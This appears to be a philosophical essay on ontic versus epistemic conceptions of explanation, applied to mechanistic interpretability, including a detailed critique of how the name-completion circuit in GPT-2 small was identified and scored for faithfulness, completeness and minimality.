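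The second question is useful to ask about GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one, and their ablations preserved the information that a head was passing on a name. Their account of the circuit therefore mainly explains why the model writes "Mary" instead of "John". Why it writes a name at all, instead of "the" or "them", needs a separate explanation, which could involve other components.

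An ontic theorist can accept all of this and deny that it affects the answer. Over a few years, storms shape a cliff and the slow uplift of the land hardly matters, while over very long periods uplift matters and storms hardly do. We choose the timescale, but not which of the two is responsible at that timescale. Craver and David Kaplan build this into their definition of a complete explanation, which must include all and only the factors that make the difference between one outcome, $P$, and a specified alternative, $P'$. Oleksowicz objects that relevance then depends on what the researchers choose, so the definition is no longer purely ontic. But choosing a question doesn't create its answer. The eikonic view gives good reasons to be careful about what a study has explained, but weaker reasons to deny that the explanation exists in the world.

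### Explaining the tides with a force that does not exist

Bokulich's earlier paper challenges the ontic view more directly. She argues that models describing things that don't exist can sometimes explain, which would be impossible if an explanation had to be a real mechanism or an accurate report of one.

Her main example is the tides. In the usual explanation, the moon's gravity pulls harder on the near side of the earth than on its centre, and harder on the centre than on the far side. The oceans bulge on both sides as a result, and most coasts pass through two high tides a day. The stretching effect is approximately

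$$\Delta a \approx \frac{2GMr}{d^3}$$

where $M$ is the mass of the moon, $d$ its distance, $r$ the radius of the earth and $G$ the gravitational constant. The same formula gives the sun about half the moon's effect, because its distance outweighs its enormous mass. When the two line up, at new and full moon, the tides are especially high.

According to general relativity, there is no gravitational force. Masses curve spacetime, and things that seem to respond to a pull are following the straightest paths available. Oceanographers know this but still use gravitational force to explain the tides. Bokulich searched the *Journal of Physical Oceanography* and found no article on the tides that mentioned general relativity. She thinks an explanation in terms of curved spacetime would be worse because it would obscure how the tides depend on the moon, the sun and the shape of the coast.

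She thinks a model has to get this dependence right. Philosophers call it counterfactual dependence, since it concerns how one thing would have differed if another had. According to the formula, for example, a moon twice as far away would raise the tides with only an eighth of the force. The barometer fails this test, because pushing its needle down would not bring on a storm, so a model can predict very well and still fail. Since the test concerns only dependence, a model can also pass it while being wrong about what exists.

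Bokulich holds that only credentialed fictions explain, meaning those that scientists have compared with a more accurate theory or justified in some other way. For example, physicists have shown that Newton's theory closely approximates Einstein's when gravity is weak and things move slowly, as they do in the oceans. Bokulich also accepts that a fiction is no use when the question is what exists, so someone who wants to know what gravity is needs Einstein's theory.

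Michael Strevens, who takes the ontic side, has two answers to such cases. First, he divides a model into the parts that describe what made a difference and the false parts, which serve only to mark what made none. If the false parts can be separated, they don't have to explain anything. But gravitational force can hardly be a detail that makes no difference to the tides. His second answer, for theories like Newton's, is that they show what the explanation would be if they were true. Bokulich finds this too pessimistic, since oceanographers use Newton's theory to learn about actual oceans.

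A better reply is to count the dependence itself among the structures in the world. The moon's mass and distance really do make a difference to the tides, and the force is a convenient way of stating that true relation. Craver and Povich's broad definition of the ontic allows this. But an ontic explanation then no longer has to consist of parts and their activities, which is what most people expect from a mechanism.

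Hochstein adds a point that also helps the ontic side. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids flow, treat a liquid as continuous and leave out its molecules. They work for water but need changes for liquid crystals, because the molecules are often rod-shaped and tend to line up. So scientists who explain things with the equations must know something about the molecules, which the equations don't contain, to know when they can ignore them.

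### Why a satisfying story is not enough

The most common objection to the epistemic view is that it counts any story people find satisfying as an explanation. If an explanation is whatever makes a phenomenon intelligible to someone, then stress explained ulcers for as long as doctors were satisfied with that account.

Few defenders of the view accept this description of it. Bokulich calls explanation and understanding "success terms", meaning that we explain something only if we get something right about the world. Wright and van Eck hold explanations to the norms of knowledge, and nobody can know what is false. Jonathan Waskan, whom Hochstein cites, compares understanding to seeing. Alchemists felt that they understood combustion, but chemists actually understand it. Bechtel has long argued that researchers should break a system down into operations and then assign each operation to a real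 part, so a model that describes only the operations does not meet his standard.

Some people do use "epistemic explanation" more loosely. Wright and van Eck mention a paper by Marcus, on mathematics in science, in which such explanations may be useful without being true. The complaint is fair against that usage. It also has some force against Bokulich, who has to say which falsehoods are acceptable, and whose account of credentialing is more a collection of examples than a rule. But her own standards require her to answer that question, whereas a theory on which satisfaction was enough would not have to.

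Once both sides require accuracy, they agree about a great deal. In *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, Povich, who has written with Craver, reports a rough consensus that a mechanistic explanation describes, represents or provides information about a mechanism. This is close to what the epistemic conception has always held. Very little in a laboratory's daily work would change if its members switched conceptions. They would still look for the parts, check that they work as modeled, and write up the results.

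They would still disagree about whether a mechanism that nobody has described is an explanation, and whether a correct account that nobody can follow is one. The epistemic side is divided on the second question. Wright and van Eck say that the link between their conception and intelligibility is unclear, and warn against confusing explanation with understanding. For Bokulich, explanation aims at the understanding of human scientists, so an account that no scientist could follow would not achieve that aim.

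### Attempts to combine the views

Because the two sides agree on so much, some philosophers now ask what makes explanations good instead of what explanations are. Phyllis Illari proposed this change in 2013, and others call it the normative turn. It treats the ontic and epistemic views as two kinds of norm for judging a description rather than two theories of explanation. Ontic norms concern how well the description matches the real causes and parts, and epistemic norms concern how useful it is to an audience.

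Oleksowicz borrows a further distinction from Lena Kästner and Philipp Haueis, between norms, which are general instructions, and constraints, which are specific requirements that help researchers follow those norms. "Describe the causal structure" is an ontic norm. One constraint that serves it is Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement. Under this requirement, the variables in a model must correspond to the mechanism's components or their activities, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between components. "Make the phenomenon intelligible" is an epistemic norm, and researchers follow it by leaving out detail, simplifying, and looking for patterns that hold in many cases.

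Both kinds of norm apply to the diagram of the name-completion circuit. The ontic norm requires an arrow between two heads to stand for a real influence of one on the other. The epistemic norm favours sorting 26 heads into a few groups with names like "Name Mover", because readers can keep a few groups in mind. The grouping helps them even if the heads within a group behave somewhat differently.

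Illari argues that a good mechanistic explanation must meet both ontic and epistemic constraints. Without the ontic constraints, we are no longer explaining how a mechanism produces the phenomenon, and without the epistemic ones, we don't get the understanding we wanted. She gives neither priority, because any argument for ranking one above the other seems to assume that its aim matters more. She also thinks the two affect each other over time. For example, Newton's idea that bodies act on each other at a distance once seemed unintelligible, but people got used to it because the theory worked.

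Wright and van Eck welcome the change of question but think it amounts to giving up the ontic view, since only representations can meet an accuracy constraint. They add that the constraint is a truism, because everyone thinks explanations should be accurate.

Hochstein disputes the second point. He argues that the ontic constraint requires more than truth, because a good explanation has to identify the dependencies that produce or sustain the phenomenon. Some philosophers reject the constraint because they think highly idealized models can explain without doing this, so it isn't a truism. He seems right, but this doesn't help the ontic conception with the first point, because the constraint is still a constraint on representations.

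His own proposal is that every scientific explanation communicates something to an audience, represents the phenomenon, and involves commitments about what the world is like. He denies that these three dimensions are separate meanings of the word "explanation". Pointing at a pot of boiling water does not explain why water boils, though everything responsible is in the pot. A computational model of a neural circuit is no use to a class of five-year-olds, but it still has to make sense to neuroscientists. Economists can unify many facts about markets under one theory and still face Alfred Eichner's 1983 criticism that its assumptions about actual economies are false.

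Hochstein concludes that an explanation includes the background knowledge and habits of the people who use it, as well as the model or text itself. This is plausible for circuits too. A reader can't tell what the arrows between heads in a circuit diagram mean without knowing what the researchers put in place of the activations they removed, and the diagram may not show this.

The difficulty is that an explanation can do well on one dimension and badly on another, as Hochstein recognizes. In their 1952 paper, Hodgkin and Huxley described their equations both as a sufficient explanation of a wide range of phenomena and as an "empirical description" that did not explain them. Hochstein doesn't say that either remark was a slip. He compares judging an explanation to buying a used car, where we check the parts that worry us and trust the rest until something goes wrong. This is a reasonable account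 of how scientists behave, but it is less helpful when improving an explanation on one dimension would make it worse on another.

Oleksowicz looks for the answer in how research unfolds over time. Following Kästner and Haueis, he describes research as moving back and forth between ontic and epistemic norms. Evidence about the parts guides the search for a mechanism, and when a finding doesn't fit the best current model, epistemic norms help researchers decide how to revise it. He also stresses that the boundaries of a mechanism depend on the question. The arteries belong to the cardiovascular system, but they also play a part in respiration, and no fact about arteries determines a single place to draw the line. He thinks the result is still not arbitrary, because different perspectives can pick out different real features. He therefore holds an epistemic conception of what explanations are,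 but uses both kinds of norm to judge them.

### When accuracy and intelligibility conflict

Moving back and forth works until researchers have to publish a diagram or answer a question. At that point, fewer people may be able to follow a more accurate account. Kaplan once wrote that a more accurate and detailed model explains better, other things being equal. But other things are not equal when a model has so much detail that readers lose track.

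Van Eck has argued that the epistemic norms come first, since scientists have to discover a mechanism by inference before they can check any description against it. But a norm isn't necessarily more important because scientists have to apply it first. We need a thermometer to learn the temperature, for example, but its reading is still wrong if it doesn't match the actual temperature.

Craver gives the opposite answer. He thinks a simplified account may suit a lecture, but how much it explains depends on how much of the real structure it conveys. The audience's needs affect only the presentation. Bokulich thinks an explanation should sometimes sacrifice accuracy about the parts, and not just for teaching. She considers the oceanographers' account of the tides a better explanation than the relativistic one, even for people who could follow both.

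This disagreement is partly independent of the one about what explanations are. Someone who thinks explanations are representations can still put accuracy first, as the norms of knowledge would suggest, and an ontic theorist can still give a busy engineer a simplified account. Suppose researchers have traced a behaviour to ten thousand components, and a three-step algorithm gives the right output in nearly every case. If the algorithm also correctly predicts the effects of changing the relevant inputs, Bokulich could accept it as the better explanation for some purposes, provided someone had compared it with the full circuit and found where it fails. Craver would call the algorithm a sketch of the explanation, which for him consists of all ten thousand components.

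## Whether a trained network contains an explanation to be found

In most sciences, explaining something means uncovering what is hidden. Nobody had seen an ion channel when Hodgkin and Huxley wrote down their equations, and Salmon described explanation as opening nature's black boxes. But a neural network's computations can be inspected from the start. Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 small can print every number it computes as it processes the sentence about Mary and John and produces the word "Mary".

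Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this printout the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. They don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. But if nothing is hidden, it isn't obvious what researchers still have to discover.

### Complete access without understanding

Generality is only part of the answer. Researchers want to know what happens across a whole class of sentences, and one printout covers only one. The weights cover every possible input, and researchers have those too and can intervene on any activation. But the weights don't show which numbers belong together or what a group of them stands for. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) quotes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compares a network's parameters to a binary computer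 program. People can run and copy such a program without knowing how it works.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. The comparison is a little misleading, because no list of visible things would have included electrons, but a feature is already present in the activations, much as a face is present in the pixels of a photograph. Researchers find a feature by recognizing it in numbers they already have.

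Whether the printout already explains the output depends on one's theory of explanation. It looks very good by Hempel's standards, because the output follows from the weights and the sentence, which are the conditions, and the rules of arithmetic, which serve as laws. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that philosophers' existing accounts of explanation already apply to neural networks, and treat interpretability as a separate question. Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that these accounts don't apply to deep networks as they would to any natural phenomenon. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that the network already contains an explanation, and that it is better than the printout.

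### Ur-explanations and explanatory faithfulness

They want to explain generalization, a network's ability to handle inputs that were not in its training data. Their argument is based on compression. In their terms, a system has structure when a description of what generates the observations is shorter than the observations themselves. For example, a table of a pendulum's positions over an hour would be very long, but an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce it. The world has structure, so data sampled from it does too, and a network that generalizes must have learned some of that structure. A network trained on random data can memorize its examples, but they contain no structure that would let it generalize.

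They conclude that such a network contains "ur-explanations" (from the German prefix for something original). They define these as idealized explanations of the network's behaviour on a range of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned. They contrast this with treating the network as an oracle. An oracle might always be right about the stock market and still give an investor no reason to buy a share except the oracle's past record.

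Only some patterns of activations belong in an ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that activations represent something only if they pass three tests, which they take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose a group of activations in GPT-2 small seems to represent the fact that "John" has occurred twice. First, a probe should be able to read this fact from the activations. Second, removing the information should make the model worse at choosing a name. Third, if a researcher copies the activations into a run on a sentence in which "John" occurs only once, the model should behave as if it had occurred twice. The third test is needed because something that can represent must also be able to misrepresent. An attention head that carries the information without affecting the output would pass the first test and fail the other two.

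Ayonrinde and Jaburi can then say what it takes for an explanation to fit the network and not just its outputs. An explanation $E$ is explanatorily faithful to a model over a set of inputs $D$ to the extent that

$$s_i(d) \approx x_i(d) \quad \text{for every layer } i \text{ and every input } d \text{ in } D$$

where $s_i$ is the intermediate state that $E$ gives for layer $i$ and $x_i$ is the model's actual activation there. Behavioural faithfulness compares only the outputs. An algorithm that discards the repeated name and one that works out the grammar would both write "Mary", so only explanatory faithfulness could tell us which of them describes the model.

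The definition is hard to apply because a readable algorithm works with names, while GPT-2 small works with long lists of numbers. Somebody has to decide which numbers count as "John has occurred twice" before comparing the two, and the definition gives no method for deciding. It also seems to allow a table that simply records the activations for every input in $D$, since the table would match them perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude this later in the paper by requiring the causal structure of the explanation to match that of the model at each stage, because a table of recordings has no such structure.

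### Why the printout passes every test

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the larger product around it, which may include search tools or several models. An ontic explanation refers to real things. As a counterexample, they give the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This describes a sequence of causes, but the aether does not exist. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from beginning to end without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" fails this condition, although tungsten atoms are real. They say little about falsifiability, but presumably it requires that some observation could show the explanation to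 be wrong.

The full printout meets all four conditions. It concerns the network itself, it lists weights and activations that really exist, it leaves no gaps, and a single wrong digit would refute it. It is also perfectly faithful, because its intermediate states are the network's own. So neither the definition nor explanatory faithfulness distinguishes the explanation researchers are looking for from the printout they could already produce.

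The idea that separates them is that a good explanation compresses what it explains. But a zip file of the weights would also be shorter than the weights, and no easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi more or less admit this, and say that explanations are the compressions that help people understand. This is an epistemic norm. Craver would apply it only later, but researchers can't wait, because they already know every cause at the level of individual numbers and still need the norm to help determine which explanation they are looking for.

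An ontic theorist might try to make the selection without mentioning people. Craver's relevance requirement already excludes most of the printout, but many components shift the output by a tiny amount, so somebody has to decide how small an effect counts as none. Compression is more promising, because how far data can be compressed depends on the data (apart from the choice of language) and not on its readers. Finding a short description of a network's behaviour would therefore be a discovery about the network. But the shortest exact description need not be readable, and an approximate one requires us to decide which errors to tolerate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that one also has to choose how to measure precision.

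Their term "ur-explanation" has two senses, one for each side of this problem. In one passage, the explanation consists of the network's computations, outputs and activations together. Every network then contains one, but it is hard to see what it includes that the printout does not record. If the ur-explanation is instead an idealized account, as they define it, then it leaves things out, and we need a standard for what to leave out. The claim that networks contain explanations is trivially true if the whole computation counts as one, but bold if an explanation has to be short and organized around meaningful features.

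### What has to be real

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ontic condition applies to descriptions, and it requires only that the things a description mentions exist. They cite Salmon and write that ontic explanations "consist of real, physical entities", which sounds like the claim that the mechanism is the explanation. But their example is a sentence about a pen, which fails because the aether it mentions does not exist. On Craver's view, a sentence can only report an explanation. Wright and van Eck could accept the condition as Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it. A circuit diagram that showed real attention heads with all the arrows in the wrong places would satisfy it, though it would fail on faithfulness.

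The condition is also worded in terms of belief, so the story about the pen is not ontic if we don't believe in the aether. Physicists of the 1850s did believe in it and could have called the story ontic by this wording, which is strange for a condition about what is real.

The word "physical" is also a problem, because the same paper describes neural networks as "inherently abstract rather than physical systems". Rabiza discusses a related objection from strict mechanists, who want a complete explanation to cover the physical parts. A neural network is a mathematical specification, and computers usually simulate it with matrix operations instead of giving each neuron its own physical node. The same part of a chip may compute one attention head and then another.

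Rabiza replies that accounts of networks can be sketches of mechanisms that deliberately omit structural detail. He also argues that networks can count as mechanisms because of what their parts do, regardless of what they are made of. He borrows a comparison from Gualtiero Piccinini, who holds that an abstract computing machine relates to a real one roughly as a triangle in geometry relates to a triangular object. Rabiza leaves open what kind of thing a network ultimately is.

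This is enough for research, since the account of why GPT-2 small writes "Mary" would be the same on any hardware. It is more awkward for the strong ontic claim. If explanations are "full-bodied things", the explanation of "Mary" should be a set of voltages, and these differ between machines. An ontic theorist can answer that the explanation is the pattern of dependence that all the machines share. But that pattern is general, which again raises Wright and van Eck's question of how anything general can be a cause.

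### The no-miracles argument, used twice

Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real. Instead they adapt an argument for scientific realism that Hilary Putnam made famous. Scientific theories make accurate predictions about new cases. Satellite navigation, for example, relies on the theory of relativity, and it works. This success would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. We should prefer an account that needs no miracle, and so believe that our best theories are approximately true and that the things they mention exist.

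They begin by substituting the network for the theory. Like a theory, a trained network is a compact product of data that predicts new cases, and networks have been very successful at tasks from playing Go to writing code. This success would be miraculous if their internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They conclude that the representations correspond at least roughly to things in the world, and that there are ur-explanations to find.

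A network's success can have several causes that are not miracles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves note that a network may have memorized answers or may rely on a collection of faulty shortcuts. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe a case somewhere in between. The image model CLIP learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. When researchers stuck a label naming another object on, say, an apple, CLIP classified the picture by the label. It had presumably learned, correctly, that writing in a picture is a good guide to the text around it, but ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal this. Success therefore suggests that a network has learned something about the world, but does not show what it has learned.

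Critics of the original argument also reply that scientists discard theories that fail, so it is unsurprising that the remaining ones succeed. This reply applies even better to networks, because training adjusts the weights until the predictions improve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that this explains how we came to have a successful network, but not how the network succeeds on sentences that were not in its training data. That seems to me a good defence of the argument's second premise, though it doesn't address the problem of shortcuts.

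The larger problem is that this part of the argument concerns how the network relates to the world, whereas interpretability researchers need their description to match the network. A network can have a mechanism worth finding even where its outputs are wrong. GPT-2 small occasionally assigned a higher probability to the wrong name, and something inside it produced those outputs too. A network could also track the world very well through computations that nobody could describe more simply.

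Ayonrinde and Jaburi then repeat the argument with the researcher's explanation in place of the theory. Suppose the explanation predicts the relevant information in the activations very well at every layer, and interventions show that those activations pass Harding's tests. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation did not resemble the ur-explanation, so it is probably close to faithful.

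This version at least concerns the right relation, but how surprising a coincidence is depends on how many candidates researchers have tried. If a program screens 1,000 possible circuits, one of them correct, and each wrong circuit has a 1% chance of passing, about ten wrong circuits will pass along with the correct one. A circuit that passes then has only about a one in eleven chance of being correct. Philosophers have made the same objection to the original argument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a version by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that avoids the mistake, but they don't develop it for networks.

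Few explanations meet the first condition. Their example of one that does is an account by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a network that does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They say that some other explanations do less well layer by layer, and change the model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation. They think their argument supports statistical tests of circuits, but that the tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak.

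They also claim that the ur-explanation is unique. A footnote cites an appendix for the argument, but the appendix only states the claim in its closing summary, and in the published version the footnote points to a missing reference. The no-miracles argument can't establish uniqueness either, because thermodynamics and molecular physics both predict the behavior of steam well, and both can be approximately true. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) give a more direct reason to doubt uniqueness.

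### Recognizing a pattern in known numbers

Kästner and Crook call a system opaque to someone who doesn't know its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning robust patterns that sustain its behaviour and matter for that person's goals. A pattern is any arrangement that is not random. Someone can therefore have every number in a network and still find it opaque, because they have yet to discover the patterns. The definition is partly ontic, since the pattern must really sustain the behaviour, but it also depends on what people want to know.

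They recommend looking for these patterns as biologists do. Researchers break a capacity into simpler ones (decomposition), find which parts perform them (localization), and sometimes rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). Their main example is the work of Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The team generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron, then used these images to sort the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families, one of which seemed to detect curves. They then traced the weights from the curve detectors back to the input. Filters for simple edges and textures feed into detectors for line fragments. These feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which feed into the curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the team says a few English sentences can describe its algorithm.

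To test whether the neurons responded to curves in general or only to a limited set of curved objects, the team showed them artificial curves and found that neither colour nor fill made a difference. One of the researchers also set the weights of a blank network by hand, following the team's account of the algorithm, and the network responded to the same images in much the same way as the original.

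Kästner and Crook regard the rebuilding as a severe test, one the account would probably have failed if it were wrong. The rebuilding is good evidence that the described algorithm can detect curves, but similar responses alone show only behavioural faithfulness. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm comes mostly from tracing its weights. The rebuilding also shows that the printout lacks an account of what the weights are for. Setting them by hand required such an account, whereas copying the trained weights would have produced a perfect match without teaching anyone anything.

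This was a small part of one network. Rabiza notes that InceptionV1 has 22 layers and millions of parameters, and that success with a small subsystem doesn't guarantee that a large model can be decomposed as neatly. Kästner and Crook reply that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that researchers can only find out how far a network can be decomposed by trying. They also think researchers have better prospects with networks than with brains, because researchers can perform any experiment on a network and see all of its effects.

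### One decomposition or several

Kästner and Crook hold that which patterns count depends partly on who is asking. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation varies with the interpreter's concepts and aims. Someone who has to guarantee the safety of a critical system needs more detail than someone who wants to steer a model roughly in one direction. The tools also involve assumptions, since anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features correspond to directions and that only a few are active at a time. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose explanatory virtues for comparing explanations.

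This is compatible with their realism if one structure allows many descriptions. The measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, because a shorter ruler follows more of the inlets, but once we choose a ruler, the coastline determines the result. A network's structure might likewise determine what its features are at a given precision. The unique ur-explanation is harder to accommodate, because if it is an idealized account, each level of precision would seem to have its own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could keep a single one by identifying it with the entire computation, but that would make it the same as the printout.

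Williams and colleagues question the assumption of uniqueness, which they find in papers that describe searching for a network's "ground truth" features or carving networks at their joints. The assumption affects how researchers interpret their results. Rabiza describes a study in which researchers at Anthropic broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and could make the description coarser or finer by changing the number of features. With a larger number, one feature often splits into several. If there is one true set of features, this splitting is a sign that the method hasn't found it yet, but Williams and colleagues think it may not be a failure.

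They point to biology, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, organs and molecules without assuming that one level is the real one. For example, a nerve cell's firing is a single activity in an account of a brain circuit but has its own mechanism in an account of ion channels. They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that different aims call for different models. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than how well it matches a unique "real" structure.

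The biological examples don't support a claim this strong. Craver also accepts levels of mechanisms, and the firing and the ion channels don't compete, because the ion channels are part of the account of the firing. A realist could say the same about coarse and fine features as long as the fine ones fit inside the coarse ones. Pluralism has a stronger case when two decompositions both work but neither fits inside the other. Williams and colleagues give a reason to doubt that there is only one good decomposition, but any decomposition that supports interventions still has to get some causes right, so the ontic norm applies to it.

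### If some of it is beyond human understanding

Researchers also assume that people will be able to understand what they find. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes the field as guided by the belief that networks have a mechanistic description that humans can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this belief into a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Let $C_M$ be the concepts a machine uses and $C_H$ those its human interpreter has. Some machine concepts will be missing from $C_H$ only because nobody has learned them yet. The others are alien concepts:

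$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H$$

Some concepts might affect a machine's computation even though no explanation could make them understandable to people. One principle, in its strong form, holds that people can understand everything important for the machine's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. Its weak form holds this only for most of the important behaviour. Both forms require the explanation to be fairly short, so its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters.

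Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the principle is true and ask others to prove or refute it. They suggest that some intelligences may be universal explainers, much as any universal computer can simulate any other. The printout example shows why this parallel is not enough. Given enough time, a person could work through GPT-2 small's calculation by hand, write down "Mary" at the end, and still not know why the model gave it a higher probability than "John".

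Kästner and Crook are optimistic for a different reason. Biologists have repeatedly invented concepts for unfamiliar systems, and Olah's team borrowed one of them, the network motif, to describe patterns that recur in InceptionV1. This is some evidence that missing concepts are a temporary problem, though Kästner and Crook grant that neuroscientists still lack a comprehensive account of the brain. Rabiza is more doubtful, because interpretability methods often pick out features too subtle or abstract for people to recognize, and because in some systems each component may depend so heavily on the others that studying them separately explains little. For those systems he suggests explanations based on the overall pattern of connections.

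If the principle is false, the two conceptions differ in the same way they do over any mechanism too complex to follow. On the ontic view, the network contains an explanation that people can't understand, while on Bokulich's view it contains only a mechanism. Wright and van Eck could perhaps accept an accurate account as an explanation even if only another machine could use it.

An account full of alien concepts could be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, as well as explanatorily faithful. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, it would be a valid result of mechanistic interpretability. Yet they say the field can't succeed in explaining networks to people if even the weak principle is false. They therefore rely on a fifth condition, that explanations be understandable to humans, but leave it out of the definition.

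## How researchers establish that they have found a circuit

Most papers in mechanistic interpretability claim only that a particular circuit carries out a particular behaviour, not that the network contains an explanation. To support this claim, researchers choose a behaviour and a set of prompts, decide what counts as a component, ablate components, select a subgraph, score it, and work out what each part does. They make choices at every step, but they can't choose how the network responds. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small is the best-studied example.

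### Behaviour, prompts and components

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. As their main measure of success, they chose the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Given these choices, the result depended on the model, and it averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. But the correct name had an average probability of only 49%, so about half of the probability went to words that this measure leaves out.

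They also chose to build the circuit only from attention heads, each at a particular position in the sentence, and left the MLPs running throughout. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but when they removed all the later ones at once, the model could no longer do the task. So the 26 heads depend on MLPs that the study did not analyse.

### Ablating components and selecting a subgraph

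Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that mattered by working backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. While the model processed a sentence like the one about Mary and John, they replaced one head's activation with its value from a matching sentence with three unrelated names. They made this replacement only along the head's direct route to the output, which bypasses all other heads. If the logit difference fell sharply, that head had been directly supporting "Mary".

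Three heads in the late layers stood out, and Wang and colleagues named them Name Mover Heads. Patching two others, the Negative Name Mover Heads, raised the logit difference, which means these heads normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The researchers then looked for heads that influence where the Name Movers attend and found four, the S-Inhibition Heads. Tracing back one more step, they found heads that respond to the repeated name.

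When they removed all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads. The final circuit contained 1.1% of the possible combinations of head and position.

The network determines how much each patch changes the output, but researchers decide how small a change they can ignore. Researchers now automate much of the search for circuits, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) describes the main methods. ACDC goes through the edges, or connections between components, and removes those whose ablation has the least effect. Faster methods estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Researchers still have to set a threshold or a size for the circuit.

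### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested their circuit in three ways. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, and $F(M)$ that of the full model. Their test of faithfulness, meaning behavioural faithfulness, was

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

This gap is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

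A circuit can do well on this test and still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose that two identical circuits run side by side and either is enough to produce the right name. A researcher who found only one of them would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore required completeness, which means that the circuit and the model should still behave alike after both lose the same set of components $K$:

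$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

There are too many sets to check them all. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, a search designed to make the gap as large as possible, which found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference (the match with the other 87% is a coincidence).

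Minimality requires every component to contribute something. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other components whose removal would make that head's contribution visible. With that set removed, also removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in every case. This standard is lenient because the researchers could choose a different set for each head.

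They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its gap was only 0.1, so it was at least as faithful as the full circuit, but random removals easily showed that it was incomplete. Faithfulness alone would have given them no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

### Assigning roles

Wang and colleagues looked at where each head attends and what it writes, because a high score doesn't show what the heads do. The Name Movers gave an average of 59% of their attention to the correct name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit.

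The S-Inhibition Heads were harder to interpret. They attend mostly to the second "John" and could be passing on either the name or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues built inputs in which these two signals conflicted, and found that both mattered but position mattered more. They then patched the earlier heads that detect the repetition. Patching in activations from sentences with a different position signal lowered the logit difference almost as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

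"Discard any name that occurs twice" is therefore a loose description, because the model mostly avoids copying from the position where the repeated name first appeared. The researchers supplied the labels and the hypotheses, but they could not have learned this from the three-step algorithm, which would work equally well if the model avoided the name itself.

Wang and colleagues also used these roles to predict that, if the model relies on repetition, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong name more often. They tested passages in which an extra sentence mentions "Mary" again before John hands over the milk. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence that repetition matters, although they acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing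 the circuit.

### One circuit, several scores

Later researchers often correct faithfulness for what remains when everything has been ablated, written $F(\varnothing)$:

$$\text{normalized faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose that a full network scores 4.0, the fully ablated network 0.5 and a circuit 3.5. The circuit's normalized faithfulness is (3.5 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or about 0.86. Another researcher ablates the same network by a different method, under which the fully ablated network scores 0 and the same circuit 2.4. Normalized faithfulness is now (2.4 − 0)/(4.0 − 0), or 0.60. Neither researcher has made a mistake, but one could report a success and the other a partial failure.

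Real scores vary at least as much as this. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components, edges or longer paths
- what value to insert
- which token positions to change
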